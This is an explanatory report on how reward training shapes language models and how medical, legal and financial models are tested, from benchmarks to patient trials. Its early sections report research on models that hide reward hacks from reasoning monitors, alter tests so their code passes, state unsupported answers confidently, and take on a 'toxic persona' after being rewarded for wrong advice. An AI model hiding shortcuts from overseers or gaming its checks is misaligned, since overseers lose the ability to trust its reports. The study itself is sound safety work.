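Even if a grader scores the explanation as well as the answer, the model can raise its score by changing what the explanation says without changing how it reaches the answer, because the grader reads only the explanation and can't see what produced the answer.

Suppose a model sometimes takes a shortcut that always passes the automatic check, while honest work passes 80% of the time. A pass earns 1 point. The developer wants to discourage the shortcut and subtracts 0.5 points whenever the reasoning mentions it. Honest work then earns 0.8 on average, an admitted shortcut 0.5 and an unmentioned one 1. The formula for the optimum gives these shares:

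| Rollout | Start | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 80% | 89% | 84% | 42% |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 18% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 2% | 6% | 15% | 58% |

The penalty cuts the total number of shortcuts by almost half under light optimisation, but under stronger optimisation the model takes the shortcut in most rollouts and never mentions it. Mentions fall steadily throughout, so a developer who counted only mentions would see steady improvement.

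Google has described a real case. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

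- terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions
- the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This drop is much smaller than 61%, so the model probably also became vaguer about the hacks it did mention. Software that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

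In a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly level after Google hid the reasoning. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause, though the comparison involves only two runs. Dragan and Popa cite this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The size of the effect may vary between models, because some have more control over their written reasoning than others. Cheng reports that Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's on a test of this ability, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored unusually high, which nobody knew when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

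A developer can still take into account how the model reached its answer. The process reward that worked in the gene–disease experiment scored the supervisor model's requests, not its description of the search. Likewise, for the ramipril request, a rubric criterion such as "refers to the latest kidney test" rewards a sentence that the model can learn to write for every patient. A log of the records that the model opened is harder to fake. It can show that the model never opened a result it claimed to have checked, but it can't prove that the kidney result affected the decision.

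### Rewarding wrong advice on purpose

Reward training can also change how a model behaves on tasks it was not trained on. The best-known examples involve emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer leads to malicious behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

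In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether a reward could have the same effect without any bad examples to imitate. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini in four areas: health advice, legal advice, car maintenance and programming. In each area, they rewarded one version for wrong or insecure answers and another for correct ones. They then asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

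The models rewarded for wrong answers became increasingly misaligned as training went on. The effect was substantially stronger in a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training. About 10 of the 44 test questions concerned health, so the test partly overlapped with the health model's task, but the effect also appeared in other areas. After supervised fine-tuning on wrong car advice, a GPT-4o model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money to a user who needed cash quickly.

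A reward is one number per answer, so it contains much less information than an example answer. The team therefore suspected that the training was strengthening something the model had already learned. To look for it in GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers, and turned each one up or down.

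The team named the most influential feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The team's explanation is that a model learns many characters in pre-training, some of whom would give bad advice. If rollouts in the style of such a character earn more reward, training makes the character more common, along with its other habits.

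The models' reasoning fits this account. Those rewarded for wrong advice were much more likely to mention taking on another identity, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Penalising such remarks might have removed this clue without removing the behaviour.

Emergent misalignment was easy to reduce, by the team's own test. They further trained the GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code, using about 120 correct examples. With secure code, the misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. With correct health advice it fell to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The original model came from supervised fine-tuning, so a reward-trained model might not recover as quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment so that it reappears only in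 certain contexts, which a low score on 44 general questions would not rule out.

### Errors that a real project could make

A hospital is more likely to use a grader that misses a way of cheating than to reward wrong advice deliberately. Wang and colleagues also tested this mistake, training two copies of a model from the o3-mini family on programming tasks. One copy's grader didn't detect when the model altered the tests its program had to pass, while the other copy had a stricter grader. By the end of training, the first copy cheated about 80% of the time and the second almost never.

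Both copies scored 0% on the 44-question test, so the cheating had not produced a generally malicious model. But the copy that cheated was more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. It was also more likely to state an answer confidently when the question required a tool it couldn't use. With the strict grader, false claims of this kind became less common during training.

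For a medical model, the equivalent would be reporting that a patient's drugs don't interact when it had no access to the interaction database. *Why do models task game* provides weak supporting evidence. Across many models, those that cheated more on tasks also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use software that doesn't exist. That correlation could have another cause, such as how much each developer cares about honesty.

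Wrong answers in the training data are another realistic error. When Wang's team mixed correct health advice with subtly wrong advice written by a model, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, the threshold was 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, before the misalignment test detected anything, so it might serve as an early warning.

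Mistakes made by people had much less effect. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and wrong mathematics answers written by people. Misalignment stayed below 1% among models that still wrote coherently, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. One possible reason is that ordinary mistakes don't look like the work of a character who gives bad advice on purpose. This is reassuring because hospital records contain many honest errors. However, these experiments used supervised training, and a reward can repeatedly select for one kind of error.

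Rewarding approval is also a realistic mistake, and its effects on other tasks seem modest. Liang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models only on shopping advice, then ran them on general tests of truthfulness and privacy. The table compares the original model with one trained on customers' immediate approval and one trained on ratings given after a simulated result.

| Test | Original model | Immediate approval | Simulated results |
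|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting made-up answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Spotting made-up content in summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| Spotting made-up content in dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| Average accuracy on a second set of hallucination tests | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| Changes its answer to suit the user's preferences (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Refuses to reveal private email addresses | 62% | 58% | 71% |

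Training on immediate approval made every score in the table worse, but most of the changes were small, and those of a point or two may be noise. The two largest drops, 7 points each, were on yes-or-no questions about whether a text contained made-up content. Guessing would score about 50% if both answers were equally common, so the model had lost nearly all of its modest ability to detect such content. These questions don't measure whether the model itself lies more. On the shopping task itself, however, rewarding approval did severe damage.

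The model trained on simulated results did better than the original on every test in the table and improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. A better reward for shopping advice thus seems to have made the model somewhat more truthful in general. Comparing the two trained models is more informative than comparing either with the original, because the two differed mainly in when the rater gave feedback.

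*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* suggests that it is risky to tolerate reward hacking even where little is at stake, such as padding in advice about skin creams. After fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking that caused only minor harm, a model's rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning on tasks without any oversight also raised the rate of hacking that required the model to evade oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes this kind of transfer easier, and the training used examples instead of a reward. But the models hacked some of the serious tasks even before this training.

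When a refined model behaves badly outside its task, the cause may be an earlier training stage rather than reward training. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning as a stage with a large influence on the safety of Google's models, and Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was already present after that stage. Before changing the reward, a developer should run the same tests on the model as it was just before reward training.

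## Tests of refined models: benchmarks, simulated consultations and clinical trials

Tests that are easier to run usually provide less evidence about how a model affects patients. A developer can mark exam questions automatically within minutes of a training run, but a trial that follows patients can take years, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Most tests of reward training are therefore exams and graded conversations, and there are far fewer studies of doctors or patients using the trained model.

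### Exam questions

MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, was long the standard test of medical models. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model called Darwin answered every question correctly. Once a model has a perfect score, the test can't show whether further training helps. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, dropped three other knowledge tests for the same reason.

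Small models still have room to improve on exams, but their exam scores don't always reflect serious damage to their answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training cut the 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness score by more than half, while its MedQA accuracy barely changed, from 69.0% to 68.9%. At 4 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model with the best appropriateness score had the lowest MedQA score, so a developer choosing by exam results would have rejected it first.

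General chat benchmarks can also miss a decline in performance on health questions. Wang and colleagues deliberately added a bonus for phrases of blessing to a HealthBench reward. The resulting model scored 43.2 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, the two models scored 10.7 and 10.6, respectively.

Exams are still useful for detecting lost knowledge. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the rubric training in *ConRub-Med* raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench Hard, the 1,000 most difficult HealthBench conversations, from 9.46 to 33.17. The same training lowered the model's accuracy on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult specialist questions, from 22.41% to 17.55%.

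### Graded conversations

The KMed report, from the South Korean company NAVER, gives one of the clearest measurements of what a reward stage adds. The team trained Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open 31-billion-parameter chat model, to answer questions from patients and doctors. After every training stage, they tested it on HealthBench Hard and on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations written by physicians. In about a third of these, the physician was trying to make the assistant fail.

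| Latest training stage | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.95 | 37.92 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.50 | 45.91 |
| Reward from fixed rubrics | 42.97 | 58.08 |
| Reward from rubrics rewritten during training | 46.04 | 59.62 |

The two reward stages added 13.7 points on HealthBench Professional, compared with 8.0 from supervised fine-tuning. But a larger model, Kimi-K3, wrote the fixed rubrics, and the rubrics in the last stage were based partly on four other models' answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from those models' knowledge, transferred through the rubrics. The team also didn't test whether a second round of supervised fine-tuning would have done as well. This is plausible because fine-tuning alone matched the rubric rewards in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

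Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, and the scores in the table are not adjusted for length. A separate experiment in the KMed report shows how much this can matter. The team trained two versions of the model with the same rubrics, rewarding one with the sum of the points and the other with a single overall mark.

| Reward | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted for length | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted for length |
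|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points added up | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| One overall mark | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

The model rewarded with summed points scored higher than the one rewarded with an overall mark before the scores were adjusted, but lower afterward. Its answers had grown to about twice the length of the other model's. The team chose the overall mark, which also did better than the sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. This agreement makes the result more credible, because the KMed model is several times larger and the two teams used different training data.

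*InclusionMed* provides the most recent comparison of leading models' length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional. The table shows six of the ten models the paper analysed in detail, and the median of all ten.

| Model | Assessment and diagnosis | Treatment planning | Safety and ethics | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
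| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.8 | 55.5 | 48.4 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 27.6 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.8 | 39.1 | 21.0 | 61.4 |
| Median of ten models | 59.1 | 53.0 | 48.8 | 69.1 |

All ten models scored lower on treatment than on diagnosis. This may be because reward training has concentrated on diagnosis, or because rubrics penalise sensible plans that differ from the one their author preferred. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. An average score can also hide large differences between models in particular areas. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about 3 points behind Gemini 4 Argon in diagnosis, but 15 behind in treatment and 30 behind in safety and ethics.

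A rubric score also doesn't measure how many answers are dangerous. A benchmark of 1,100 requests from primary care doctors for specialist advice measures this directly, using experts' ratings of how much good or harm each possible action would do. Following the advice of the 20 language models and four clinical AI tools tested could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed.

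This complicates the case for shorter answers, because a model that learns to write less may also fail to recommend a necessary test. Developers who add a length penalty should count harmful omissions before and after training with it.

### Simulated consultations and patient records

Most of these tests grade a single reply. Only 79 of the 388 benchmarks that *InclusionMed* collected involve several rounds of interaction, although a doctor's work usually does.

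PhysicianBench, one of the tests in the InclusionMed index, gives a model access to a simulated health record system, where it has to look up information, carry out actions such as entering an order, and document them. The test has 100 cases with 670 checkpoints. A case counts as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint, so a model can get most steps right and still leave many patients with an incomplete or wrong result. The ten leading models failed 912 of their 6,700 checkpoints, or 13.6%. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per case, a model with that failure rate would complete about 38% of cases if its failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in difficult cases, so the true figure should be higher.

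Simulated consultations test whether a model can obtain information by asking for it. *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes a randomised study of AMIE, a diagnostic model whose developers trained it on consultations between simulated doctors and patients. Specialists compared its remote consultations with those of 20 primary care doctors and rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. The study evaluated the finished system, so it doesn't show which part of the training produced this advantage. The *ResidencyRL* results are more informative about the effect of reward training because that team compared Gemini 3.5 Flash before and after it.

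Microsoft's MAI-DxO has had the most publicity. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results in October, when the study appeared in *Science*. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

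凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, points out that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle such hard cases, but the comparison included neither. The patients were also simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft has planned a hospital study.

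### Which part of the system earned the score

As Murphy and Saenz explain, MAI-DxO organises the questions and tests while the system is running and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so its 83% doesn't count as a success for reward training. 凤凰网 reports that, in the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with Microsoft's method adding to it. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Reward training probably contributed to those models' abilities, but so did their pre-training data, size and supervised examples. The study doesn't include a version of GPT-5.5 without its reward stage, so nobody can calculate how much that stage contributed.

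Product settings can also have a large effect. TokenFeed's *AI beats doctors at their own jobs doctors provided the benchmark* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional by itself and 59.0 when configured for OpenAI's clinician product. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. TokenFeed is an anonymous site, so these figures need some caution. If they are right, the configuration added 10.9 points, close to the 12.2 that KMed gained from its fixed rubrics, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different graders. A hospital comparing a new product with an old one could easily mistake a better prompt or search tool for better training.

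To isolate the effect of the reward stage, a developer has to test the model immediately before and after it, with the same prompt, tools and grader. A third copy should receive supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, because otherwise the gain might come from seeing more medical material. Repeating the training also helps, since a single run may do well by chance. The KMed comparison meets the first requirement but lacks the supervised copy and the repeated runs.

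Even a good comparison may test a different model from the one people use. The KMed team trained separate specialist models for exams, diagnosis and conversations, then trained a single student model to reproduce their abilities. The student scored 50.2 on HealthBench Professional and kept only 57% of the conversation specialist's gain. A hospital that installed the student would get a model that scores about 9 points lower than that specialist.

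Companies that sell medical products have little reason to run such comparisons on patients. They want to know whether the product is better than ordinary care, which is also what patients need to know. But if it isn't better, the developer can't tell from that result whether to change the reward, the prompt or the screen that the doctor sees.

### Doctors and the public using a model

When a model advises a person, the result also depends on how that person uses the advice. In a randomised experiment linked to the benchmark of severe errors, 101 US generalist physicians worked on cases with either AI assistance or conventional resources. Those with AI did better, but they often left out valuable recommendations from the AI and still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had adopted those recommendations, their answers would have been better than both the ones they gave and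 the AI's.

A reward that scores only the model's text can't improve this, because the model gets the same reward whether or not the doctor notices the recommendation. A developer could instead reward the decision a doctor makes after reading the answer, but that requires a doctor, or a convincing simulation of one, for every rollout. It would also reward persuasion, which is dangerous when the model is wrong.

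Members of the public have even more trouble using these models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published by Bean and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

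The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and current models may be better at asking for missing details. A more lasting result is that simulated patients, when the team used them in place of the participants, failed to predict the problems that real people had. Developers who train on simulated patients can therefore expect some of the improvement to disappear with real ones. Because no participant was ill, the trial measured people's choices rather than their health.

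### Trials with patients

RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses, is an early example of a system trained on patient records and then tested on patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes how it combined supervised learning from doctors' doses with reward training against a model of how patients' glucose responds. The team compared its doses with those of junior and intermediate-level doctors, then tried it on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

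The patients' average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycaemia. However, the trial had no control group. Hospital patients with high glucose usually improve when somebody adjusts their insulin every day, so the fall doesn't show that the system did better than a doctor would have. The absence of severe hypoglycaemia isn't very reassuring either, because with 16 patients the true rate could be as high as 17%. The trial did meet its stated aim of showing that the system could be used under supervision.

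Piette and colleagues tested a reward-trained policy in a larger, randomised trial, published in 2022 as *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*. The 278 participants had chronic back pain, and the policy decided how much of a therapist's time to give each patient. The control group received ten weekly 45-minute telephone sessions. For the others, the policy chose each week among a full session, a 15-minute call and a recorded message, and learned from the patients' reported step counts and how much pain interfered with their lives.

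After three months, the policy's patients were doing about as well as the control group, with less than half the therapist time. After six months, 37% of the policy's patients had a meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the control group. The policy could learn from real patients because a wrong choice was unlikely to hurt anyone before the next week's decision. The trial is therefore encouraging for low-risk care, but it provides little evidence about treatment with insulin or vasopressors.

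The largest field test of a language model so far is probably the one at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025). OpenAI took part in the study. The clinics used AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and the researchers gave the tool to only some clinicians. In the 5,666 visits that independent doctors reviewed, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

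The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 49,000 patients, and many people in primary care recover whatever the clinician does.

The Penda study offers the best evidence here that a language model can improve routine care. But it compared GPT-4o combined with a carefully designed warning system to no tool at all, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from the warning system. Another clinic could install the same model with a worse interface and see no benefit.

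### Detecting one more severe error per thousand patients

Suppose doctors make a severe error with 0.1% of patients, and a hospital wants to know whether a new model doubles that rate to 0.2%. Half the patients get ordinary care and half get care with the model. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

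where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With 0.001 and 0.002, this gives about 23,500 patients per group, or 47,000 in total. The trial would expect roughly 24 severe errors in one group and 47 in the other. For a 90% chance of detection, it would need about 63,000 patients.

The hospital needs more patients if it randomises doctors instead of patients, as Penda did, because one doctor's patients tend to have similar results. With 100 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, it needs about 94,000 patients, twice as many.

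Existing tests are very small compared with these numbers. If Penda's 5,666 reviewed visits were split evenly, the expected number of severe errors would be about three without the tool and six with it. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations, so a model with a severe error rate of 0.2% would make about one severe error in the whole test.

Checking the decisions may be harder than finding enough patients. A large health system handles 47,000 repeat prescriptions quickly, but checking them at five minutes each would take about 3,900 hours. Restricting the trial to high-risk patients would reduce this work. If their error rate is 1% and the model might raise it to 2%, about 4,600 patients are enough, but the trial would provide little evidence about everyone else.

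A hospital could also start with a small trial and keep counting errors after wider use begins. This is reasonable if the hospital has decided beforehand how many errors will make it stop. But if the error rate has doubled, detecting the increase will take thousands of patients, and some of them will have been harmed by then.

### Tests in law and finance

Law and finance also have benchmarks, but fewer tests with practitioners and clients. In PRBench, the collection of professional rubrics by Akyürek and colleagues, the best models of 2025 earned 39% of the points on the hardest finance tasks and 37% on the hardest legal ones. Newer models probably do better. Like HealthBench, PRBench grades written answers and doesn't measure what happens to clients.

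*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 127 law students completed six legal tasks with o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason, while Vincent AI looked up legal sources for a language model to use. Both tools made the students much faster and improved some of their work. Students using o1-preview made more false claims about the law than students without AI, while those using Vincent AI made about as many. This difference cannot be attributed to reward training, because only Vincent AI could look up legal sources.

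The closest financial equivalent to a patient trial is *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a field experiment by Otis and colleagues with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave some owners an adviser based on GPT-4 and the rest a standard business guide, then tracked revenue and profit. On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well benefited, but those who had been struggling did nearly a tenth worse than similar owners without the adviser. Because the experiment compared a finished product with a printed guide, it doesn't show whether reward training helped or hurt.
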